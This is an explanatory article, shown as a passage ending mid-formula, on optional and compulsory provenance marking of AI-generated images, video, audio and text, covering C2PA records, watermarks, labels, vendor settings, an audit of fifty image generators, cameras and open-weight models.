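# Optional and compulsory provenance marking of AI-generated content

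## How provenance marks work and who can leave them out

A provenance mark is a signal attached to or embedded in a picture, video, sound recording or text that records how the item was made. Some marks are hidden and read by software, either as signed metadata stored in the file or as an invisible watermark in the content. Others are labels or spoken notices that people can see or hear. AI companies, camera makers and news organisations have adopted provenance marks over the past few years, and several governments now require them, but in most settings someone in the process can still leave the mark out.

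According to OpenAI, images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface carry two hidden marks: signed metadata in a format called C2PA, and a watermark called SynthID. The user doesn't have to ask for either. An image program that runs on the user's own computer may instead offer provenance data as a box in its export window, and if the user leaves the box empty, the file has no mark. If the user posts a picture from each program, a stranger with the right software may be able to trace the ChatGPT picture to OpenAI's tools, but will find no mark showing that a model made the other.

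### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body. The public knows the marks as Content Credentials. The standard calls the signed block of metadata a "manifest", but California law uses that word for visible labels, so "record" is less likely to confuse readers.

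The tool that creates or exports the picture first writes assertions, which are statements about the file. C2PA (2025) lists twenty standard assertions and makes two compulsory. One records the actions behind the file, such as "created" or "edited", and has a field for identifying any AI system that performed them. The other, the hard binding, contains a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the file's bytes so that altering any covered byte gives a different number. The tool then lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key signed exactly this claim.

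A forger can also make a public key, however, so a certificate authority, a firm that vets applicants, issues a certificate that ties the key to a known signer. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check websites. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts, and a conformance programme vets both the authorities and the products that sign. The signer is hardware or software, not a person. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, an independent review from 2025, traces this to January 2024, when C2PA removed identified humans from its core standard. A newspaper that wants its name in the file now adds a separate identity statement under a second certificate.

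A time-stamp from an outside authority usually completes the record. Without one, the record stops validating once the signing certificate expires.

The viewer's software then works through the record in the other direction. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, sets out the checks in its version of May 2025:

1. Find the record, in the file or at an address to which the file points.
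2. Recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the record.
3. Follow the signer's certificate up to an entry on the trust list.
4. Verify the signature on the claim.
5. Confirm that the certificate was in force, and not revoked, at the time of signing.

A failed check means something different at each step. If the software finds no record, the viewer learns nothing about the picture's origin. If the hashes differ, the cause is unknown, according to the specification. Somebody may have changed the file, or the software may have found the wrong record. If the certificate doesn't lead to an entry on the list, the software rejects the claim as untrusted. A small developer's tool would fail in the same way even if its claims were accurate.

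A record that passes validation is shown only to be intact and to carry a listed signer's signature. C2PA says explicitly that validation involves no judgement on whether the record's statements are true. The record can also be incomplete. When an editor imports a picture that has no record, the specification treats the gap as information, not a failure, so a collage's record can validate even if the collage contains an unmarked AI picture.

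Signed metadata does not survive a screenshot, because the screenshot is a new file made from what was on the screen. Re-encoding a picture, which means saving it at another size or quality, changes its bytes, so the hash in the signed record no longer matches even if the record stays in the file. Platforms routinely re-encode pictures for reasons unrelated to deception.

### Invisible watermarks

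A watermark avoids the problem because it is part of the content itself, made through small changes to pixels or sound or, for text, through the choice of words. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google applies to all of its AI-generated imagery, which had marked over ten billion images and video frames by that date.

A watermarking system for images can use two neural networks. An encoder *f* takes a picture *x* and returns a marked version *f(x)*, and a decoder *g* looks for the mark. Engineers train the two together, applying random edits such as cropping and compression to the marked pictures so that the decoder learns to find the mark in damaged copies. The marked picture must satisfy *d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε*, where *d* measures how different the two pictures look and *ε* is the largest difference the designers allow. The encoder can also hide a payload,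 a string of bits that identifies, for example, which model or customer produced the picture. A larger *ε* allows a more durable mark, but people may notice it, and a longer payload is harder to recover.

The detector and encoder must share a secret, usually called the key. In a system like SynthID, much of the secrecy lies in the trained networks, although Gowal and colleagues note that payloads derived from private keys matter more once a company publishes an encoder or decoder. According to IPTC, outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a watermark whose method is public, so an open one such as Adobe's TrustMark protects against accidental loss of metadata but not against deliberate removal.

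The decoder's raw output is a score, so the detector needs a threshold for counting a picture as marked. Gowal and colleagues set it using a calibration set of *n* unmarked pictures. For a new picture, they count how many calibration pictures score at least as high, add one, and divide by *n* + 1. With 999 calibration pictures, a new picture that outscores them all gets 1/1000, so a detector that flags only such pictures keeps false alarms to 0.1%. A second test works in the opposite direction, using a set of pictures known to carry the mark. When the two tests are inconclusive, the detector can abstain, which seems better than forcing a yes or no answer for a badly damaged file.

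The same researchers expect platforms and search engines to run decoders on most of what people share. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a million unmarked pictures would yield about a thousand false alarms.

Some watermarks survive editing much better than others. Google's team applied 30 kinds of everyday edit to 10,000 photographs and set each detector for 0.1% false alarms. SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partners, detected 99.98% of marks when the strength of the edits was random and 99.72% at the harshest settings. The nearest rival, Meta's Watermark Anything, detected 90.62% and 83.37%. On harsh combinations of edits, one variant of TrustMark fell below 5%. The common claim that watermarks survive screenshots is therefore true of only some watermarks. Google was also testing its own product, and the test covered only everyday edits, which a determined attacker would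 go beyond. In its paper, the team calls perfect security impossible and says it aims to make attacks difficult and expensive.

A negative watermark check proves only that the detector did not find its own pattern. OpenAI explains on its public checking page that it detects a signal only if its tools processed the file and a supported signal remains. "No signal" is therefore the expected result for a genuine photograph, an unmarked picture from another company's generator, or a ChatGPT picture whose marks did not last.

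### Visible labels, fingerprints and logs

A visible label needs no detector. If it is part of the pixels, it survives screenshots and re-encoding as well as the picture does, but people can crop it out or paint over it. Gowal and colleagues regard visible watermarks as ineffective now that deep learning can erase them. If a website draws the label over or beside the picture, the label is not in the file, so a downloaded copy won't have it. A missing label is very weak evidence that a picture wasn't made with AI, and a label is not much stronger evidence that it was, since anyone can type "made with AI" onto a photograph.

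Fingerprinting leaves a picture unchanged. Young, Vaughan and colleagues analyse it in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, as one of three technologies, alongside signed metadata and watermarks. The provider computes a compact numerical description of each output and stores it. To check a picture later, software computes the same kind of description from it and searches the store for a similar one. A screenshot or a re-encoded copy can still match, because the software works from the picture itself. Plain logging is cruder. The provider keeps its outputs or exact hashes of them, and an exact hash matches only an exact copy.

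The weakness of fingerprinting is false matches, which increase in proportion to the size of the database. If each stored item had a one-in-a-billion chance (an invented figure) of accidentally matching an unrelated picture, a search of ten billion items would return about ten false matches. Storage also costs money, so Gowal and colleagues expect providers to delete old entries. A failed search may mean that the provider never made the picture, that it made the picture so long ago that the entry has been deleted, or that later edits changed the picture too much for it to match.

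If a file loses its C2PA record, software can use a watermark or fingerprint to find a stored copy, an arrangement that C2PA calls a durable Content Credential. Because fingerprints match only approximately, C2PA recommends that a person review any record recovered by fingerprint. Recovery also requires that someone has stored a copy, and in 2025 World Privacy Forum found that few such stores existed.

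### Marking the synthetic and marking the authentic

People want provenance marks both to flag synthetic content and to vouch for authentic content. A mark can tell a viewer who comes across the image of the flooded station that a model made it. A photojournalist's camera can also sign a picture at the moment of capture, so that readers can trace it back. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images* notes that camera manufacturers and news organisations use the same standard as its image generator. *Content Credentials* (Wersényi and Koech, 2026) describes the approach as shifting the burden of proof from the consumer of content to its producer.

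Optional marking is much better at supporting real photographs than at exposing fake ones. A photographer who hopes to be believed has every reason to sign, and forging a signature is hard. But someone who wants to pass off a synthetic picture as real can simply leave it unmarked, which takes no skill if the tool makes marking optional.

The two aims also give a missing mark opposite meanings. An unmarked picture looks real if people expect marks on AI output, but suspect if they expect marks on genuine photographs. The bodies that promote the standard do not agree on how to interpret a missing mark. C2PA tells the public to assume nothing about a file from its lack of credentials. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), which the American agency wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, agrees that missing credentials should not automatically lower trust, but warns that wide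 adoption may lead the public to suspect unmarked media anyway. IPTC, by contrast, looks forward to a time when the absence of C2PA metadata will itself indicate that content might not be trustworthy.

### From the model to the viewer

The flooded station passes through several hands on its way to somebody's phone, and each of them can drop the mark.

The model developer is the first party that can leave the watermark out. Some watermarks form while the model generates the picture. Google chose a design in which the model produces an unmarked picture and a separate encoder adds the watermark afterwards. It had good reasons, chiefly that a single encoder can serve every present and future Google model. But Gowal and colleagues also list as an advantage that such a watermark is easier to "simply turn on or off". If a developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can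 also leave the watermark off.

The system provider, EU law's term for whoever supplies an AI system under its own name, comes next and is often the same company. It runs the encoder and arranges the signing, and it may exempt certain customers or kinds of media. Even a provider willing to mark content has a technical reason to make exceptions. Logos, sparse drawings and black-and-white images have few places to hide a pattern, and the SynthID paper observes that leaving specific content unmarked can significantly improve the balance between quality and robustness.

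The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, such as a news site that orders the station picture to illustrate an article on flood risk. The site's publishing software cuts the picture into several sizes, and each needs a new signature. Deployers also remove provenance data deliberately, sometimes for good reasons. Old records can reveal where a source was standing, and few tools can yet redact them properly, so IPTC advises news publishers to strip all C2PA data at publication and sign a new record containing only what they will vouch for. A publisher that follows this advice has to remember to restate that a model made the picture.

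An individual user can avoid a provenance mark by taking a screenshot, running the file through an editor that does not sign, or choosing a generator that does not mark its output. C2PA recommends that tools write a record at significant moments such as first creation or export, and an export window is a natural place for an opt-out checkbox. The standard has changed its position on how much control users should have. An earlier version of the specification stated that creators and publishers "always have control" over whether provenance data is included. In the May 2025 version, C2PA only "strongly encouraged" toolmakers to offer control over certain data. The newer wording allows a toolmaker to mark everything and offer users no choice.

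The platform then re-encodes the upload. LinkedIn shows a Content Credentials pin on marked pictures, but IPTC found that it serves viewers a copy without the record, so they cannot check it themselves. Finally, viewers miss the mark by default because ordinary browsers show it only if the viewer has installed an extension.

Coverage, the share of AI-generated items that reach a viewer with a readable mark, is in effect the product of the shares that keep the mark at each step. If the developer, provider, deployer, user and platform each kept the mark on 90% of items, about 59% would reach the viewer with it (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

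### Four regimes, and the difference between a duty and a guarantee

A marking setting is any control that lets someone leave the mark out, such as a menu option, a paid tier, a programming parameter or a line of code. Systems fall into four regimes according to what that setting allows.

| Regime | Output if the user does nothing | What it takes to get an unmarked file |
|---|---|---|
| No marking | Unmarked | Nothing |
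| Opt-in | Unmarked | Nothing; it is the mark that takes effort |
| On by default, with an opt-out | Marked | Changing a marking setting |
| Always on | Marked | Stripping the mark afterwards, or using another system |

One product can fall under two regimes at once, for instance if its watermark is always on but paying customers may switch off the visible label. NSA calls provenance technologies "generally opt-in", and C2PA says much the same of its standard, but "opt-in" can refer to the company's choice or the user's. OpenAI chose to adopt provenance marking, but the woman who asked ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded station did not make that choice and, by OpenAI's description, had no way to opt out.

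A legal duty to mark is a rule that requires a mark and punishes its absence. A technical guarantee is a design that prevents anyone using the system from obtaining an unmarked output. Either can exist without the other. If ChatGPT does mark every image, a user cannot get an unmarked one from it even in a country with no marking law. In a country that does have such a law, the maker of an image generator with editable code can comply by shipping it with marking switched on, yet a user can delete the line of code that adds the mark and produce unmarked images. The law may allow a regulator to fine someone, but it does not guarantee that every image will be marked.

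A technical guarantee that outputs will be marked binds a system's users, but not the company that runs it. The company can withdraw the mark or never extend it to a new kind of output, unless a legal duty binds it too. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* records that the company added watermarks to audio on July 31, 2026. On October 5, the company announced an extension to text for the EU, citing compliance with the EU AI Act.

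## Marking settings in hosted generators, editing software and cameras

Google once let cloud customers switch off the invisible watermark on generated pictures, but its newer image models always apply it. Google's visible label on videos was compulsory for most subscribers in 2025, but since August 2026 they have been able to turn it off wherever the law allows.

### Image generators for developers

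A business that uses generated images in its own product usually sends a provider's programming interface (API) requests that each contain a list of parameters. On Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, requests to the Imagen family of image models could include the parameter "addWatermark". According to Google's *Generate deterministic images*, this parameter is true unless the customer sets it to false, and every image generated when it is true contains a SynthID watermark.

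Developers who want Imagen to return the same picture each time they send the same request, for example when testing an application, must turn the watermark off. Repeatable results require a seed, a number that Google accepts only if "addWatermark" is false. Google does not explain why the two settings conflict.

On the Gemini Developer API, which also offered Imagen, Google set the same parameter to true and let no one change it. The off switch on Vertex AI was thus a product decision, since Google could evidently run Imagen without one.

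The watermark switch has probably disappeared along with the Imagen models. Google's developer reference page *ImagenGenerationConfig interface* warns that all Imagen models will shut down as early as June 2026 and directs customers to the Gemini image models, known as Nano Banana. In *Imagen 4.0 deprecation and Canada-hosted alternatives*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported receiving notice of a June 30 cut-off for Imagen 4. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* states that all images generated by the replacement models include a SynthID watermark, and the sample requests in *Generate images with Gemini*, Google's guide for cloud customers, contain no watermark parameter. Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, announced a second hidden layer, C2PA records, for pictures that Nano Banana Pro makes in the Gemini app,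 Vertex AI and Google Ads.

Amazon marked all of its Titan image generator's pictures from the start. *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes an invisible watermark and C2PA metadata on each one. Amazon says the watermark is meant to reduce misinformation, help with copyright protection and track how people use the content. A company could want copyright protection and tracking even if nobody worried about fakes.

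Neither of Amazon's watermarked image models is still on general sale. AWS set June 30, 2026 as the end of life for the second version of Titan, and AWS's *Nova Canvas* gives September 30 for the other model. Pictures already made with them keep their watermarks, but only Amazon's detector can read them, and the company has offered it only as a preview in two American cloud regions. If Amazon withdrew the detector, nobody outside the company could find the watermarks.

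OpenAI puts both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark on its images so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses, and it describes no setting that removes either. But it does not promise coverage for API models it is about to retire, including the image models gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5 and the video model sora-2. OpenAI models are also sold through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where watermark coverage varies by model and type of content, and OpenAI refers customers to Microsoft for details. A developer can therefore get less marking without changing a marking setting, by choosing an older version of an OpenAI model or using another seller.

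### Two approaches to marking text

Text generators have only recently begun to mark their output, and the two companies with the clearest documentation have chosen different defaults.

OpenAI's method, textGrain, changes how a language model chooses its words. A model normally gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then chooses one at random according to those probabilities. textGrain prepares several altered sets of probabilities, each favouring different words. A secret key selects one set, and the model chooses at random from that set. The sets are balanced so that their average equals the original. With two sets, for example, a word that had a 50% chance might get 70% in one and 30% in the other (invented figures). A single choice is not enough to reveal the mark, but over a long passage a detector with the same key can be used to find that the words follow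 the selected sets more often than chance would explain.

OpenAI applies this watermark automatically to text generated for ChatGPT users in the EU, but not for ChatGPT users elsewhere. API customers anywhere can switch it on for a whole organisation or a single project, and must select the models it covers. OpenAI cites the EU AI Act as the reason for the European default but does not say why the watermark is off by default in the API. Quality and speed are unlikely reasons, because OpenAI reports no measurable loss of quality and a negligible effect on speed.

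Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites the same law but applies its marks far more widely. Models it launches in the EU on or after August 2, 2026 support marking from launch, and Anthropic says the marks will apply worldwide, on its API and in its own applications. Text carries a watermark, and generated files carry Content Credentials where the format supports them. The trade news site DesignRush reports that users cannot opt out and that older models will get watermarks over the following months. Anthropic warns that some platforms and features may not support every type of mark.

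A text watermark that is always on can still be hard to detect. OpenAI wrote 500 prompts in English, translated them into the other 23 official EU languages and measured how often its detector recognised the marked answers, with false alarms held to 1%. Detection rates ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark for languages below 60%, which improved their detection rates. Short answers remain difficult because they usually contain too little text for reliable detection. Computer code and very factual text are also still difficult because the model has fewer words to choose between.

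### Visible labels and paid tiers

Several companies let users remove the visible label, and some charge for it. Venice, an AI chat and image service, puts its watermark on pictures and lets Pro subscribers turn it off in the image settings. Venice gives no reason in its help article and mentions no hidden mark that would remain.

Until May 2025, Google marked its AI-generated videos only with SynthID, an invisible watermark. That month it began adding a visible watermark to videos from its Veo model, with an exception for some customers (Google, 2025). In Flow, its filmmaking tool, Google put the visible label on videos by Pro subscribers but not on those by Ultra subscribers. It kept the invisible watermark on both. Business Today (2025) reported that Ultra cost $249.99 a month and called the visible label very subtle and easy to miss.

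Some customers objected for practical reasons to a label they couldn't remove. One user complained in *Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, that the star-shaped mark on Gemini pictures spoiled them for use in video. The video tool Flow treated the star as an object in the scene, so it moved or became distorted from frame to frame.

On August 14, 2026, Google announced a "Media Watermark" setting for Gemini and Flow that makes the visible label optional on pictures, video and music. Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* quotes Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president responsible for the Gemini app, describing the change as a balance "between creative control and safety". The SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata stay in the file whatever the user chooses. The setting does not appear in countries that require a visible label by law, and Google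 applies the label automatically in Flow for residents of India, South Korea and Vietnam.

Search Engine Journal describes turning off the visible label as "just a visual change", since anyone can still ask Gemini or Google Search whether a picture came from Google's AI. That is true for viewers who already have doubts, but the label was the only mark likely to affect someone scrolling past, and the picture's maker can now remove it.

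ChatGPT has no equivalent setting for pictures because, as TechRadar notes, it does not put a visible watermark on them. OpenAI did put visible watermarks on videos from Sora, which it has since discontinued.

### An audit of fifty image generators

Company documentation mainly covers products that have marking features. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 popular image generators to find out what they put in their files. The audit appeared in March 2025, more than a year before the EU's marking duty took effect in August 2026, so it measures what companies did without that requirement.

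The sample came mostly from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store. The researchers sorted the systems by how each one obtains its model, since this affects who is able to add a mark:

- End-to-end systems, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, run on a model that the same company developed.
- API-based systems send requests to another company's model and acknowledge doing so.
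- Hugging Face systems run on the website of that name, where developers share models. The sample included five of the most downloaded image models and five trending applications.
- Own-brand systems use a model from elsewhere without disclosing which one.

The team generated at least two pictures with each system on standard settings. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's or, if the system refused, of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. The team then read each file's metadata and ran C2PA's checking tool and detectors for the two watermarks they could test. One watermark was Google's, and the other was an open-source one that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use. They also searched each provider's documentation, and its code where available, for mentions of marking.

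| Type of system | Number tested | Hidden mark on all pictures | Hidden mark on some pictures | Visible label, fixed | Visible label, removable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| API-based | 15 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Own-brand | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Rijsbosch and colleagues report adequate watermarking in 38% of systems and adequate deepfake labelling in 8%. "Adequate" is generous for the watermarking figure, which counts all 19 systems with any machine-readable mark, including five that marked only some of their pictures. Without those five, the figure falls to 28%. Six of the 19 used only ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can delete or rewrite. Five used the C2PA standard and eight used an invisible watermark. The researchers doubt that most of the techniques they found are robust enough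 for the EU's rules. The study credited only three systems (DreamStudio, Gemini and ChatBox) with a watermark on every picture.

The 8% figure comes from a stricter test, which counts only systems with a visible label that the user can't remove. Nine systems put a visible label in the picture, but five of them let the user remove it, three through a paid version and two as a free option. The other four did not. All nine labelled every picture, including the one of the PhD student, because labelling everything is simpler than working out which prompts would produce a deepfake.

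The audit may have missed some marks. A company could have used a private watermark without disclosing it, and some systems had no download button, so the researchers had to save pictures in other ways that may have lost metadata. The percentages are shares of systems, so ChatGPT and an obscure phone app count equally. The share of AI pictures with a mark could therefore have been much higher than 38%, or lower if people made most of their pictures with unmarked tools.

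The audit's most useful finding is probably the difference between the first row of the table and the others. Eight of the ten companies running their own models marked their pictures, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Many of those 40 ran on models whose developers used watermarks in their own products or code, but the watermark often wasn't included with the model. Apps that added a mark generally used a different kind from the model's developer. Outside Hugging Face, only three of the 40 systems had a provider in an EU country.

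Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest commercial reasons for the pattern. Many of the companies that mark also run a search engine or a media platform, or train models on data from the web, so they benefit from recognising synthetic pictures. Visible labels cost little to add but annoy users, and small companies use them to persuade users to buy a subscription.

The results for the best-known products are already out of date. In the audit, ChatGPT's images had a C2PA record but no detectable watermark. OpenAI now also adds a SynthID watermark. Gemini's images had no visible label in the audit, but Google later introduced one and then made it optional.

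### Editing software

Adobe's Firefly generator had one of the better results in the audit, putting both a C2PA record and a fixed visible label on its pictures. Adobe's editing program, Photoshop, makes the record optional, at least in a version from mid-2026. Users can decline Content Credentials when prompted during export, even if they have just used an AI tool to remove an object and fill the gap. The exported file then has no signed record of the edit.

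Some Photoshop users have complained that the program attached credentials to every export although they had used no AI and had disabled the setting. Other users could not reproduce the fault. People who edit photographs by hand may resent a mark that others associate with AI, even when the record does not list any use of AI.

### Cameras that sign on request

Leica and Nikon began adding C2PA support to cameras in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*. In May 2025, the photography site tested a browser extension that displays Content Credentials and found it mostly useless because hardly any photographs online had them. Its reporter had asked every camera manufacturer why adoption was so slow. The manufacturers were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while the publishers were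 waiting for more cameras to support it.

On professional cameras, signing has tended to be a service that the photographer sets up. In 2025, for example, owners of Nikon's Z6III had to obtain a certificate from Nikon and load it onto the camera before it would sign anything.

That September, a photographer discovered a fault in the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. The camera would sign the result even if one of the source files had no credentials. Someone could therefore load a picture from elsewhere, combine it with a blank shot and get a file with Nikon's valid signature. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

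The camera signed something it shouldn't have, without anyone breaking the cryptography or stealing a key, so a validator that checks hashes and certificates could not have detected the problem. Revoking the certificates was also an imprecise remedy, because they covered genuine photographs as well as any forgeries.

Sony has since extended signing to professional video with its PXW-Z300 camera, according to *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes the C2PA standard.

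### Phones: Samsung's choice and Google's

Phones take most of the world's photographs, so they matter more than professional cameras for how widely photographs are marked. Samsung and Google have adopted the same standard but use it for different purposes.

Samsung's Galaxy S25, released in early 2025, attaches a C2PA record to a picture only if the owner has edited it with AI. PetaPixel called this backward, arguing that it is easy to prove a photograph real and unchanged but very hard to prove one fake. If every genuine photograph carried a record, the site said, people could distrust any picture without one, and it would no longer matter whether the makers of fakes marked their work.

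The criticism seems right about the individual photographer. Someone who takes an honest picture with a Galaxy S25 has no record to prove it, and a validator can't distinguish the file from an AI-edited picture that has lost its metadata. But PetaPixel's alternative would work only if nearly every camera and phone signed its pictures and the records reached viewers. Until then, distrusting unsigned pictures would mean distrusting most real ones. Samsung's rule at least lets viewers identify some AI edits, provided the person who made the edit leaves the record in place.

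Google (2025) built C2PA support into the camera app and Google Photos on its Pixel 10 phones, which sign photos at capture using the Tensor G5 processor and a separate security chip, the Titan M2. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026) describes the system as marking genuine photos when they are taken. In May 2026 Google announced that it would extend the provenance records to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. The Content Authenticity Initiative credits the Pixel 10 with bringing provenance to millions of people's everyday photography. From 2028, California law will require new capture devices sold in the state to offer a provenance mark.

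### The conformance programme

A camera's record is of little use if other companies' software rejects it. C2PA launched its conformance programme in 2025 to check that products create, read and validate records consistently, and it lists those that pass in an online directory, the Conformance Explorer. OpenAI joined the directory in 2026 as a "conforming generator product", which OpenAI says gives platforms a trusted way to read its records and pass them on.

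Search Engine Journal reported in August 2026 that Google has nearly 40 conforming products that use the same Google checking software, Credentio. Credentio is now open source, so other developers can build the same checks into their applications without sending users' files to Google.

Conformance concerns the quality of the records a product writes. The programme's stated aims don't include making products write a record for every file, so an editor could write flawless records and be on the programme's list while still letting users export pictures without one.

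## Models that anyone can download and run

A company that hosts its own image generator can mark every picture because customers never handle the program that makes the pictures. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own computer with whatever software they like.

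The developer can still put a mark in the accompanying software or in the weights. A user can switch off a mark in the software within seconds, without changing the model. A mark in the weights is harder to avoid and doesn't need the user's cooperation, but it often fades when people modify the model for ordinary reasons.

### Marks added by surrounding code

People can run Stable Diffusion XL, an image model from Stability AI, through Diffusers, a free code library from Hugging Face. The library generates an image with the model and then passes it to separate watermarking code. An option called "add_watermarker" controls whether the watermarking code runs.

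Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion XL*, the reference page for version 0.38 of the library, states that when the user leaves the watermark option unset, images get an invisible watermark only if a separate watermarking package is installed. Marking is therefore opt-in for anyone who doesn't already have the package.

Stability AI's *stable diffusion xl refiner 1.0*, the guide to a companion model, tells users to install the watermarking package along with the other software they need. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* recommends the watermark because it can help other applications recognise synthetic pictures, but it also gives the setting that turns the watermark off, for users who follow other rules on distributing images safely.

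Some people have harmless reasons to turn off the watermark. In the Hugging Face post *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images*, a user compared pictures made with and without the watermark, zoomed in, and found specks in the marked one.

Hugging Face could delete the option, but users could still edit the code. The first open release of Stable Diffusion also added its watermark after generation. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) note in *The Stable Signature* that a user could remove it by disabling a single line of code.

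Publishing the code also makes the watermark easy to forge. A copy of the Stable Diffusion XL watermarking code on Hugging Face contains the entire hidden message, a fixed 48-bit string. Anyone can embed the same bits in a real photograph, so finding them is weak evidence that a model made the picture.

The watermark in the first release was fragile too. Fernandez and colleagues built their own version of the method and recovered 86% of the bits from untouched pictures, but only 52% after a severe crop and 51% after a change in brightness, close to the 50% that guessing would get.

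### The signing-key problem

Signed metadata is also harder to secure on a user's own computer. A hosted service keeps its private signing key on its own servers, but a developer who ships the key inside a downloadable program gives every user a copy. The developer can scramble the key, but the program has to unscramble it before signing, and the computer's owner can inspect everything the program does. If the source code is public, the owner can read where the unscrambling happens.

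Anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements in the developer's name about any file, and validators will accept them. The certificate authority can revoke the certificate once it learns of the leak, but revocation also affects honest users of the program, as Nikon's did.

Developers can protect the key in several ways, but each has a cost:

- **A separate key for each copy.** One leak then compromises only one certificate. But a certificate authority would have to vet a huge number of anonymous users, and each could still sign false statements with their own key.
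- **A security chip.** Google's Pixel phones keep their signing keys in one. The chip stops the owner from copying the key, but on an ordinary computer the owner also controls the software that tells the chip what to sign.
- **A signing server.** The program sends the file's hash to the developer, whose server signs the record. The key stays secret, but the server has to trust what the user's program reports about the file, and the program can no longer sign offline.

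Signed metadata can't ensure that the output of downloadable models carries a mark, even if the cryptography works and the signing key is perfectly protected, because a user can run the model and save the file without the metadata. A stolen key is more useful for making a fake look like a photograph that someone has vouched for than for avoiding a mark.

The developer can put a watermark in the model's weights before release and keep the detector. This avoids the problem of storing a separate secret key on the user's computer.

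### An image decoder that draws the mark

In 2023, Fernandez and colleagues, most of them at Meta, showed how to build a watermark into latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. These models first create a compressed description of a picture, called a latent, and then use a network called a decoder to turn it into pixels. The method, Stable Signature, changes only the decoder, so that every picture it produces contains the same hidden string of bits.

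The developer first trains two networks, as for an ordinary image watermark. One hides bits in pictures, and the other, the extractor, reads them back. The developer then keeps only the extractor.

The extractor reads a string of bits from any picture, including a genuine photograph. At first, the bits it reads from unmarked pictures are biased toward 0 or 1 and correlated with one another. The developer adjusts the extractor's output so that each of these bits behaves like an independent, fair coin toss. Without this step, the developer couldn't calculate the false-alarm rate.

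Next, the developer chooses a signature *m*, for example 48 random bits, and fine-tunes the decoder, which means training it a little further. In each round, the decoder rebuilds some training pictures from their latents and the extractor reads the results. The training minimises

*L = L*ₘ + *λL*ᵢ

where *L*ₘ measures how far the extracted bits are from *m*, *L*ᵢ measures how different the picture looks from the one that the original decoder would have drawn, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The fine-tuning uses fewer than 500 pictures and takes about a minute on one graphics processor. The decoder ends up hiding most of the signal in textured areas, where people are unlikely to notice it.

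To check a picture, the developer extracts 48 bits and counts how many match the signature. If the number of matches *M* reaches a threshold *τ*, the detector flags the picture. For an unmarked picture, *M* is like the number of heads in 48 coin tosses, so the false-alarm rate is

P(*M ≥ τ*) = Σ C(48, *k*) / 2⁴⁸, summed from *k = τ* to 48.

With a threshold of 41 matches, this comes to about three false alarms per ten million unmarked pictures.

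Fernandez and colleagues also tried a far stricter threshold, with a calculated false-alarm rate of one in a billion. The detector still found 99% of unedited pictures, 84% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of pictures that had been cropped, changed in brightness and compressed. Watermarking barely changed a standard measure of image quality. The team used an image generator trained on Meta's own collection of licensed pictures, not a public release of Stable Diffusion.

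The team also found that removing the mark by retraining the decoder was difficult without visibly damaging the pictures. Someone with the original, unmarked decoder could erase the mark much more easily, and someone with the extractor could both erase and forge it. The method therefore relies on the developer keeping the original decoder and the extractor private, which is no longer possible if it has already published an unmarked version.

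Stable Signature can also trace individual users if each receives a copy with a different signature. Training a new decoder for each person is slow, so Fei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *OmniMark*, designed a decoder that can take on a new 48-bit signature in less than a tenth of a second. They also trained it to keep the signature when its weights shift slightly, so that later fine-tuning would do less damage. But they assume that users don't know the mark exists. This may suit a company that licenses private copies to customers, but it doesn't suit a public download, where everyone gets the same file and the developer may well advertise the watermark.

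### Teaching a language model to write marked text

Most text watermarks, including OpenAI's textGrain, work by changing how software picks each word from the model's probabilities. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can use software that picks words in the ordinary way and get unmarked text. They may do so without realising it, because their software may not include the watermark.

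Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, asked whether a model could learn to produce the mark by itself. One of the watermarks they tried uses a secret key and the preceding token (a word or piece of a word) to select a quarter of the vocabulary as a "green list" for the next token. The software then raises the probability of every token on that list. Unmarked text should contain about 25% green tokens, and marked text noticeably more.

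For a text of *T* tokens, *G* of them green, the detector can calculate

*z* = (*G* − 0.25*T*) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × *T*)

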